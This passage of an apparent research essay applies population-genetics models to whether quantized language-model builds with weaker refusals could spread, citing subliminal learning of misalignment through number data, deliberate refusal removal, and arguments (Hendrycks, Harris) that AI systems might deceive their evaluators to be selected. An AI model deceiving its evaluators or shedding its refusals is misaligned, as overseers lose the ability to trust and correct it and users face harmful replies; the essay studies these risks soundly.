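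It is less obvious that a student could pick up a teacher's tendencies from text that has nothing to do with them, but Cloud, Le and colleagues found that this can happen in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their basic experiment had four steps:

1. Instruct a model to love owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of numbers.
3. Remove any reply that contains something other than numbers in the right format.
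4. Fine-tune the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists.

The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the fine-tuning and about 60% of the time afterwards, although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure computer code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data before training the student. The student still gave harmful answers to neutral questions nearly 10% of the time. The original model gave none, and students of ordinary teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

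The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This makes it unlikely that the numbers contained a hidden signal that any model could learn from. It also means that training an unrelated model on a 4-bit build's replies carries little risk of this kind, though the student can still learn from visible refusals in those replies.

A 4-bit build and its 16-bit original are about as closely related as two models can be, so they meet this condition. A simplified calculation shows why some transfer is plausible. Let the student have the original weights *θ* and the teacher the weights *θ* + *E*, where *E* is the rounding error. If *E* is small, the teacher's logits differ from the student's by about *JE*, where *J* describes how the logits respond to each weight. When the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move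 by

Δ = η Jᵀ J E

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the rounding error is

Δ · E = η |JE|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's errors, whatever the text is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a related result for small training steps.

The calculation doesn't show that the student will inherit a shift in refusal. Suppose a model has two weights, each with a small error, and its logits on the training text depend only on the first weight. The student picks up some of the first error and none of the second. If refusals depend mainly on the second weight, they will barely change. The calculation also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full logits, whereas most distillation uses only the text, which carries much less information.

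The traits in *Subliminal Learning* were also far stronger than anything rounding usually causes. The teachers had explicit instructions or special training, and the students trained on thousands of examples of a single narrow type. Even so, some animal preferences did not transfer when the researchers repeated the experiment with an open Qwen model. A shift of a few points from rounding, appearing only on certain kinds of prompt, would be a much weaker signal.

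### How one could follow a shift into a descendant

None of these studies tested whether a change in refusal caused by rounding in one build carries over to a model made from that build. The family-tree studies didn't measure refusal, and the training experiments didn't use quantized teachers or parents.

Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult. A researcher could fine-tune Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama 3.2 3B and its 16-bit original on the same harmless text, then compare the resulting models on the 400 jailbreak prompts that revealed the original shift. Each fine-tuning would need several repeats because training adds its own variation. The two builds differed on 67 labels, which gives the shift a standard error of about two percentage points. If about half of the shift remained after fine-tuning, the resulting models would differ by five points, just enough to detect if they also disagreed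 on about 67 labels. Fine-tuning would probably make them disagree on more, so the test might need more prompts.

The model with the mirrored rounding error would again make a good control, since its children should shift in the opposite direction from the 4-bit model's children if models inherit the effect of the particular errors. The same comparison would work for distillation, with the 4-bit, original and mirrored models as teachers and fresh copies of the original as students.

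## Models of selection applied to the measured differences

Biologists use two standard equations to calculate how much selection changes a trait from one generation to the next. Both apply to any population in which some variants spread faster than others, so they also work for builds of a language model that refuse at different rates.

### The Price equation

Suppose people use several builds of a model, and time passes in rounds. A round could be a week of downloads or a generation of new models. Build *i* has a share *x_i* of all use and a fitness *w_i*, which is the factor by which its use grows in one round. It also has a trait value *z_i*, such as the share of harmful requests it fulfils. In the next round, its copies or descendants have the value *z_i′*, which may differ from *z_i*. If w̄ is the average fitness, the new average of the trait is

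z̄_next = Σ x_i w_i z_i′ / w̄

Subtracting the old average z̄ and rearranging gives the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + Σ x_i w_i (z_i′ − z_i) / w̄

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, the average of (w_i − w̄)(z_i − z̄) weighted by share of use. It is positive if builds with high trait values spread faster. The second term is the average change in the trait between a build and its descendants, which is zero if people only copy files.

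Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation in this way and then takes fitness itself as the trait. If descendants always have their parent's fitness, average fitness rises in each round by

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls under this assumption. It stops rising once all the remaining variants are equally fit.

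### The breeder's equation and transient variation

Animal and plant breeders use a simpler formula:

R = h²S

*S*, the selection differential, is the chosen parents' average for a trait minus the whole population's average. *h²* is the heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that passes from parents to their descendants. *R*, the response, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If a population averages 170 cm in height, the chosen parents average 180 cm and the heritability is 0.5, the children will average 175 cm.

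The formula follows from the Price equation if descendants keep a fraction *h²* of their parent's difference from the average:

z_i′ = z̄ + h²(z_i − z̄)

The covariance term is then *S*, and the second term takes back the part that descendants don't inherit.

Transient variation has a heritability of zero. Imagine 1,000 copies of one build on identical servers. Whether a copy complies with a certain borderline request depends on the load at that moment, and it does so 40% of the time. Someone sends the request once to each copy, deletes the 600 that refused and duplicates the 400 that complied. The chosen copies complied 100% of the time in the test, so *S* is 60 points. But they have the same weights and servers as the deleted ones, so they comply 40% of the time in the next round too:

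R = 0 × 60 = 0

In the Price equation, the first term adds 60 points and the second subtracts 60. Larger transient differences would make both terms larger, and they would still cancel.

The result is different if a developer trains a new model on the 400 compliant replies. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the training of a single model as development, like the growth of an organism, and applies the Price equation only to trained models and their lineages. On that view, the developer's choice of replies is part of the new model's development, and selection begins when people choose between trained models.

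### Two builds of Llama 3.2 3B

In Kaya's free-start test, the original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts and the default 4-bit build with 34.8%. Suppose each starts with half of all use, and use of the original grows 5% faster per round, a figure that is assumed rather than measured.

The fitness values are 1.05 and 1, with an average of 1.025. Each build is 0.025 from the average fitness and 5.1 points from the average compliance, so

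Δz̄ = (0.025 × 5.1) / 1.025 = 0.12 points

Average compliance rises from 39.9% to 40.0% in the first round. Each further round multiplies the ratio of the two shares by 1.05. Starting from equal shares, it takes ln 9 / ln 1.05 ≈ 45 rounds to reach a 90% share, which is a ratio of 9 to 1.

| Round | Share of the original | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 39.9% |
| 1 | 51.2% | 40.0% |
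| 10 | 62.0% | 41.1% |
| 20 | 72.6% | 42.2% |
| 45 | 90.0% | 44.0% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 44.9% |

The change slows as the original takes over, because less variation remains. The average never passes 45.0%, no matter how long the process runs or how large the advantage is, though it approaches that limit sooner with a larger advantage.

### Sorting and evolution

The average stops at 45.0% because this kind of selection only sorts a fixed set of builds, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest value. It can rise further only if someone makes new builds that inherit something from the successful ones.

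For example, suppose someone makes ten new builds in each round and keeps the most compliant. Kaya's shuffled and random versions of Llama had a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner would be about 7.7 points more compliant than its source. Five rounds would add about 38 points if each round starts from the previous winner's weights and the shifts add up. If every round starts from the original instead, the fifth winner is on average no more compliant than the first.

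The second case seems to fit the records of descent better, since few quantized builds have recorded children. Quantizing the winner again with the same tool and settings also wouldn't produce new variation, so new errors would have to come from another format or from fine-tuning in between.

Inheritance can also be partial. Suppose a variant spreads 5% faster than its rival, but in each round a share *m* of its descendants lose the trait that gives it the advantage. Its growth relative to the rival is then

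1.05 × (1 − m)

which is below 1 if *m* is more than 4.8%. So if one in ten developers goes back to the original file, the variant disappears despite being fitter. Harris describes a related effect called "survival of the flattest". A very fit type can lose to a less fit one if small mutations ruin its offspring but hardly harm those of its rival, and experiments on viruses have confirmed this.

Someone who wants a model that refuses less does not need to search for one among quantized copies, because they can remove refusal deliberately. A version of Qwen3-4B edited in this way gave harmful replies to most of Prosvirnin and colleagues' prompts. If selection on refusal does occur, such edits would produce far larger differences for it to act on than quantization does.

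### How much a user can learn from a few replies

A user can only react to the replies they receive, and one reply contains little information about the build that wrote it. With both builds equally common, each is 5.1 points from the average, so the variance between them is 5.1² ≈ 26 squared points. A single reply either complies or doesn't. At an average compliance of about 40%, that gives a sampling variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, or 2,400 squared points. Averaging *n* replies divides it by *n*:

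signal share = 26 / (26 + 2,400 / n)

| Replies per build | Share of observed variation that comes from the build |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 52% |
| 400 | 81% |

When people choose copies by what they observe, this share takes the place of *h²* in the breeder's equation. Suppose 1,000 users, half on each build, send one random jailbreak prompt and keep their copy only if it complies. About 225 users keep the original and 174 keep the 4-bit build. The kept copies all complied in the test, compared with 39.9% of all copies, so *S* is 60.1 points. But the original makes up only 56.4% of the kept copies, so average compliance rises by 0.65 points, about 1% of *S*.

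The average moved five times as far in this example as it did with the assumed 5% advantage, even though no user could tell which build they had. Selection can act without that knowledge, but only if many users react to how their copy behaves. Here, every user sent a jailbreak prompt and abandoned any copy that refused.

One can work backwards to find what the 5% would require. If a share *c* of users behave this way in each round, and new users pick builds in proportion to their remaining shares, the original's advantage is

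(1 − 0.55c) / (1 − 0.652c) − 1

An advantage of 5% would require 37% of all users to do this in every round. If only 1% do it, the advantage is about 0.1%, and the original takes about 2,100 rounds to reach a 90% share. With weekly rounds, that is 40 years, far longer than anyone is likely to keep using a particular model.

Most people would have no reason to react to the difference, because Kaya found it only on jailbreak prompts. A published ranking of refusal rates could change this by letting thousands of people choose a build based on one tester's 400 replies. The tester could also reduce the standard error of the difference from about 3.5 percentage points to about 2 by sending the same prompts to both builds.

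### When chance outweighs selection

Builds also gain and lose users by luck. Let *s* be the favoured build's advantage (0.05 in the example), *x* its share, and *N* the number of independent choices that people make in a round. Selection increases the share by about

s x (1 − x)

while chance moves it up or down with a standard deviation of

√(x (1 − x) / N)

With equal shares and a 5% advantage, selection moves the share by about 1.2 percentage points in a round. With 1,000 choices, chance typically moves it by 1.6 points, so even then selection couldn't be detected in a single round. Over many rounds, however, the random gains and losses partly cancel, while the effect of selection adds up.

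Population geneticists therefore use a rule based on the product of *N* and *s*. If it is well below 1, chance largely decides which variant wins, and if it is well above 1, selection does. For two builds that start with equal shares, the favoured one eventually takes over with a probability of about

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Ns))

| Independent choices per round | Advantage of 5% | Advantage of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
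| 10 | 62% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 52% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 73% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the formula, *N* is the number of independent choices. This may be small even for a popular model with far more than 10,000 users, because many people probably install whatever their program offers by default. If the makers of twenty programs choose the defaults and everyone else follows them, *N* is 20. At an advantage of 5%, the favoured build would then win 73% of the time. At 0.1%, it would win 50.5% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

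### Choosing by cost, speed and quality

People seem to choose builds mainly for other reasons, and Kadadekar mentions memory, speed and quality. Refusal can still change under these conditions, but only if it is correlated with what people choose. If fitness rises by *b* for each point of quality *q*, the selection term for refusal is

Cov(w, z) / w̄ = b Cov(q, z) / w̄

where *z* is now the refusal rate. When the covariance is zero, even very strong selection for quality leaves the average refusal rate where it was.

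The same formula applies if selection favours smaller builds. In the Llama example, the 16-bit original had the assumed advantage, but the 4-bit build fits more easily on a laptop. If the 4-bit build has the 5% advantage because of its size, average compliance falls by 0.12 points in the first round and then approaches 34.8%. With Qwen 2.5 3B, the same preference for small files would favour the build that continues harmful replies more often. Over many models, such shifts could largely cancel out, unless some quantization methods usually weaken refusal. Kadadekar's results for AWQ and GPTQ suggest that some do, but Prasad and Pal's results do not.

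In Kadadekar's audit, the correlation between quality and refusal is positive for some models and negative for others. This difference could easily be chance, so the audit gives no reason to expect that selecting for quality pushes refusal in the same direction across models.

The effect could still be considerable within one model. If the baseline of Llama 3.2 1B and its three builds on the audit's danger list start with equal use, and each point of BERTScore adds 1% to growth, the average refusal rate falls by 1.1 points in the first round. The AWQ and GPTQ builds scored more than eight points higher than the baseline on BERTScore and had refusal rates more than 60 points lower. In the same calculation for Llama 3.2 3B, with the baseline and two builds, the average refusal rate rises by 0.02 points. Both examples leave out the builds that kept their refusals, and the gain in BERTScore may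 partly reflect a difference in software, so the 1.1-point fall is an illustration, not an estimate.

People choose between models as well as between builds of the same model. Kadadekar points out that pooling several models can produce a correlation that holds within none of them, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. For instance, better models might refuse more on average, while within each model the better builds refuse less. Selection for quality could then raise or lower refusals, depending on whether people mostly switch between models or between builds.

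An experiment has shown selection on correlated traits in AI agents, though the agents differed by design. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a population of 20 agents that sell answers to arithmetic problems. Each agent is a language model with a slightly altered version of the same instructions. When agents go bankrupt, new agents with altered copies of the successful agents' instructions replace them. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market didn't directly reward. A control condition kept the variation and inheritance but removed the incentives, to separate the effect of selection from any tendency of the alterations to drift in one direction. The same control would be useful for quantized models, because quantization could also shift refusals in one direction without selection.

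### Hendrycks's concern and the comparison with domestication

Hendrycks argues that less restricted systems might have an advantage. An AI agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so the second will sometimes succeed where the first can't. Companies that insist on the stricter agent lose business to those that don't, and less scrupulous developers can outcompete those that build safe systems. He also argues that the amount of change depends on the number of generations, not on time, and that AI systems could go through generations very quickly.

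Refusal is a restriction of this kind, so the argument could apply to it. A build that refuses less can do some jobs that its original won't. The size of the advantage would depend on how many jobs involve requests that only the original refuses, presumably few for most users.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfish systems follow from this. In their view, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, and many breeders have produced obedient and unaggressive animals. The traits that selection favours depend on what the breeders want. They argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that it applies to AI, and then draws conclusions that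 hold only for blind selection in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich regard AI development as only marginally Darwinian in other ways. In typical biological evolution, offspring inherit from one or two parents and differ from them slightly, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from many competitors at once and make large, planned changes. They also ask whether the mutations in AI evolution would be copying errors or deliberate changes by designers, and find no clear answer in Hendrycks.

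A person decides to quantize the model, but nobody chooses the particular pattern of errors or knows in advance whether refusals will rise or fall. In this respect, quantization is closer to a biological mutation than most changes developers make. People still control which builds spread, but they may not know how those builds differ.

Breeders worked for centuries without knowing how inheritance works. Boudry and Friederich use this example to answer the objection that selection is effectively blind when nobody understands the systems being selected. Breeding experiments sometimes went wrong, and some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but this didn't make crops selfish. A 4-bit build that has lost its refusals is like one of those potatoes, because someone picked it for its useful qualities and nobody had tested for the harmful trait. Boudry and Friederich also stress that a domesticated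 system need not be safe.

In their view, competition does not always favour the less safe product either. Aviation became much safer in a competitive market because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and a serious accident can ruin an airline. A company that offers a chatbot to the public may similarly prefer a build that refuses reliably, while people who want help with jailbreak requests prefer the opposite. Selection could then favour different builds in different parts of the market. However, passengers hear about plane crashes, whereas a company may not find out that its 4-bit build's refusal rate is ten percentage points lower unless it tests for this.

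Hendrycks also suggests that AI systems could deceive the people who select them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system might hide its motives, but reply that here he assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. Natural selection could be the cause only if deception and selfishness increased over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them.

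Like the other side, Boudry and Friederich would expect dangerous results if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for resources. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures. He has less confidence in the better-known argument that an intelligent system will seek power and self-preservation whatever its goals are.

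For quantized builds, people largely retain the control that Boudry and Friederich emphasise, because they choose which files to download. But Boudry and Friederich mainly discuss selfishness and say little about side effects. People who fully control which builds they copy can still spread a change in refusals by accident.

### AI systems that design their successors

Two theories from 2026 describe AI systems that help produce the next generation. Harris models this as a branching tree of programs. Each program proposes its successors, and people decide how much computing power each successor gets, so people control fitness but not mutation. The changes can be large and never reverse, so the usual theorems about biological populations don't apply.

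In this model, average fitness doesn't have to rise. If every program designs one successor that is slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average growth factor per generation of all of a program's descendants. For example, if one program's numbers triple once and then stay constant, a program whose numbers grow by 20% every generation overtakes it in the seventh generation, because 1.2⁷ ≈ 3.6.

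Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes copies of itself. Locked copies preserve whatever success a lineage has had. An ordinary weights file behaves much like a locked copy, since people can duplicate it exactly. This makes a good model easy to keep, but copying alone never improves it.

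In Harris's model, if a program gains resources both by being useful and by deceiving its evaluators, and the two gains add up, selection increases both usefulness and deception. Harris suggests basing selection on an objective task instead of human judgement. For quantized builds, even an objective test can detect only the changes it covers. The BERTScore measurements in Kadadekar's audit involved no human judgement, but they missed the loss of refusals.

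Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how fast a population adjusts to a new environment in three ways:

- **Darwinian change:** individuals have fixed, inherited behaviours, and the best ones spread.
- **Lamarckian change:** individuals also learn, and their descendants inherit what they learned.
- **Agent-directed change:** individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

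If learning is effective enough, agent-directed change is the fastest and Darwinian change is the slowest. Darwinian change can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start. In the simple model used for Llama above, a build with a 5% advantage that starts with one user in a million needs about 283 rounds to reach half of all use. A developer who can recognise the problem and retrain the model doesn't have to wait for selection.

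Generating more variants always speeds up the agent-directed process, although the benefit levels off on hard problems. But if the test measures the wrong thing, more variants bring the population to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection by actual outcomes can eventually correct this, though Lo and Zhao note that it may be slow.

A person who makes ten builds and keeps the one with the best quality score is doing a small version of this search. Suppose refusal rates vary between the builds with a standard deviation of 5 points and have a correlation of *r* with quality. The chosen build's refusal rate then differs from the average by

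1.54 × r × 5 points

on average. With a correlation of −0.5, it would refuse 3.8 points less. With no correlation, the expected change is zero, though any particular winner could still be several points off in either direction.

### Whether current models have heritable variation

Kruijssen (2026) writes in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* that heritable variation, which evolution requires, "is not naturally present in modern AI systems". A single model can't produce variation by itself, and when developers train many models to reduce the same error on the same data, the models tend to become more alike.

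He proposes adding the variation deliberately, by making random changes to the weights of many models and letting them accumulate. He proves that in an unchanging environment, these random changes make a fully trained model worse on average, or at best no better. But when the environment changes unpredictably, one of the altered models may happen to suit the new conditions. In his simulations, which used simple linear regression and not language models, the altered group contained the best model after about 80% of the changes in environment.

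The claim about current AI seems too strong for quantized builds. Kruijssen uses "heritable" to mean persistent, and rounding errors are persistent changes to the weights that every copy of a file inherits. Two 4-bit builds of one model are therefore heritable variants by his definition. However, the changes don't accumulate from build to build, because people usually make the next build from the original model. His theorem also suggests why quantized builds would rarely be selected for quality alone. Random changes to a well-trained model mostly make it worse, so 4-bit builds are presumably popular because they cost less to run.

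*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an artificial exception to his claim. The researchers had large language models write "genomes" for very small ones, and each small model reproduces by writing out a copy of its own genome, one byte at a time. A sampling error in the copy becomes a mutation in the offspring. These errors are heritable, unlike ordinary sampling errors, because the model's output becomes its offspring.

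The small models met the conditions of variation and inheritance, but the researchers had not yet observed selection. Their simplest model copied itself too accurately to leave room for improvement, so they built a deliberately poor copier and let it evolve in a population. They also had to give it parts that mutations could change in small steps, because errors in ordinary program code tend to stop the model from working.
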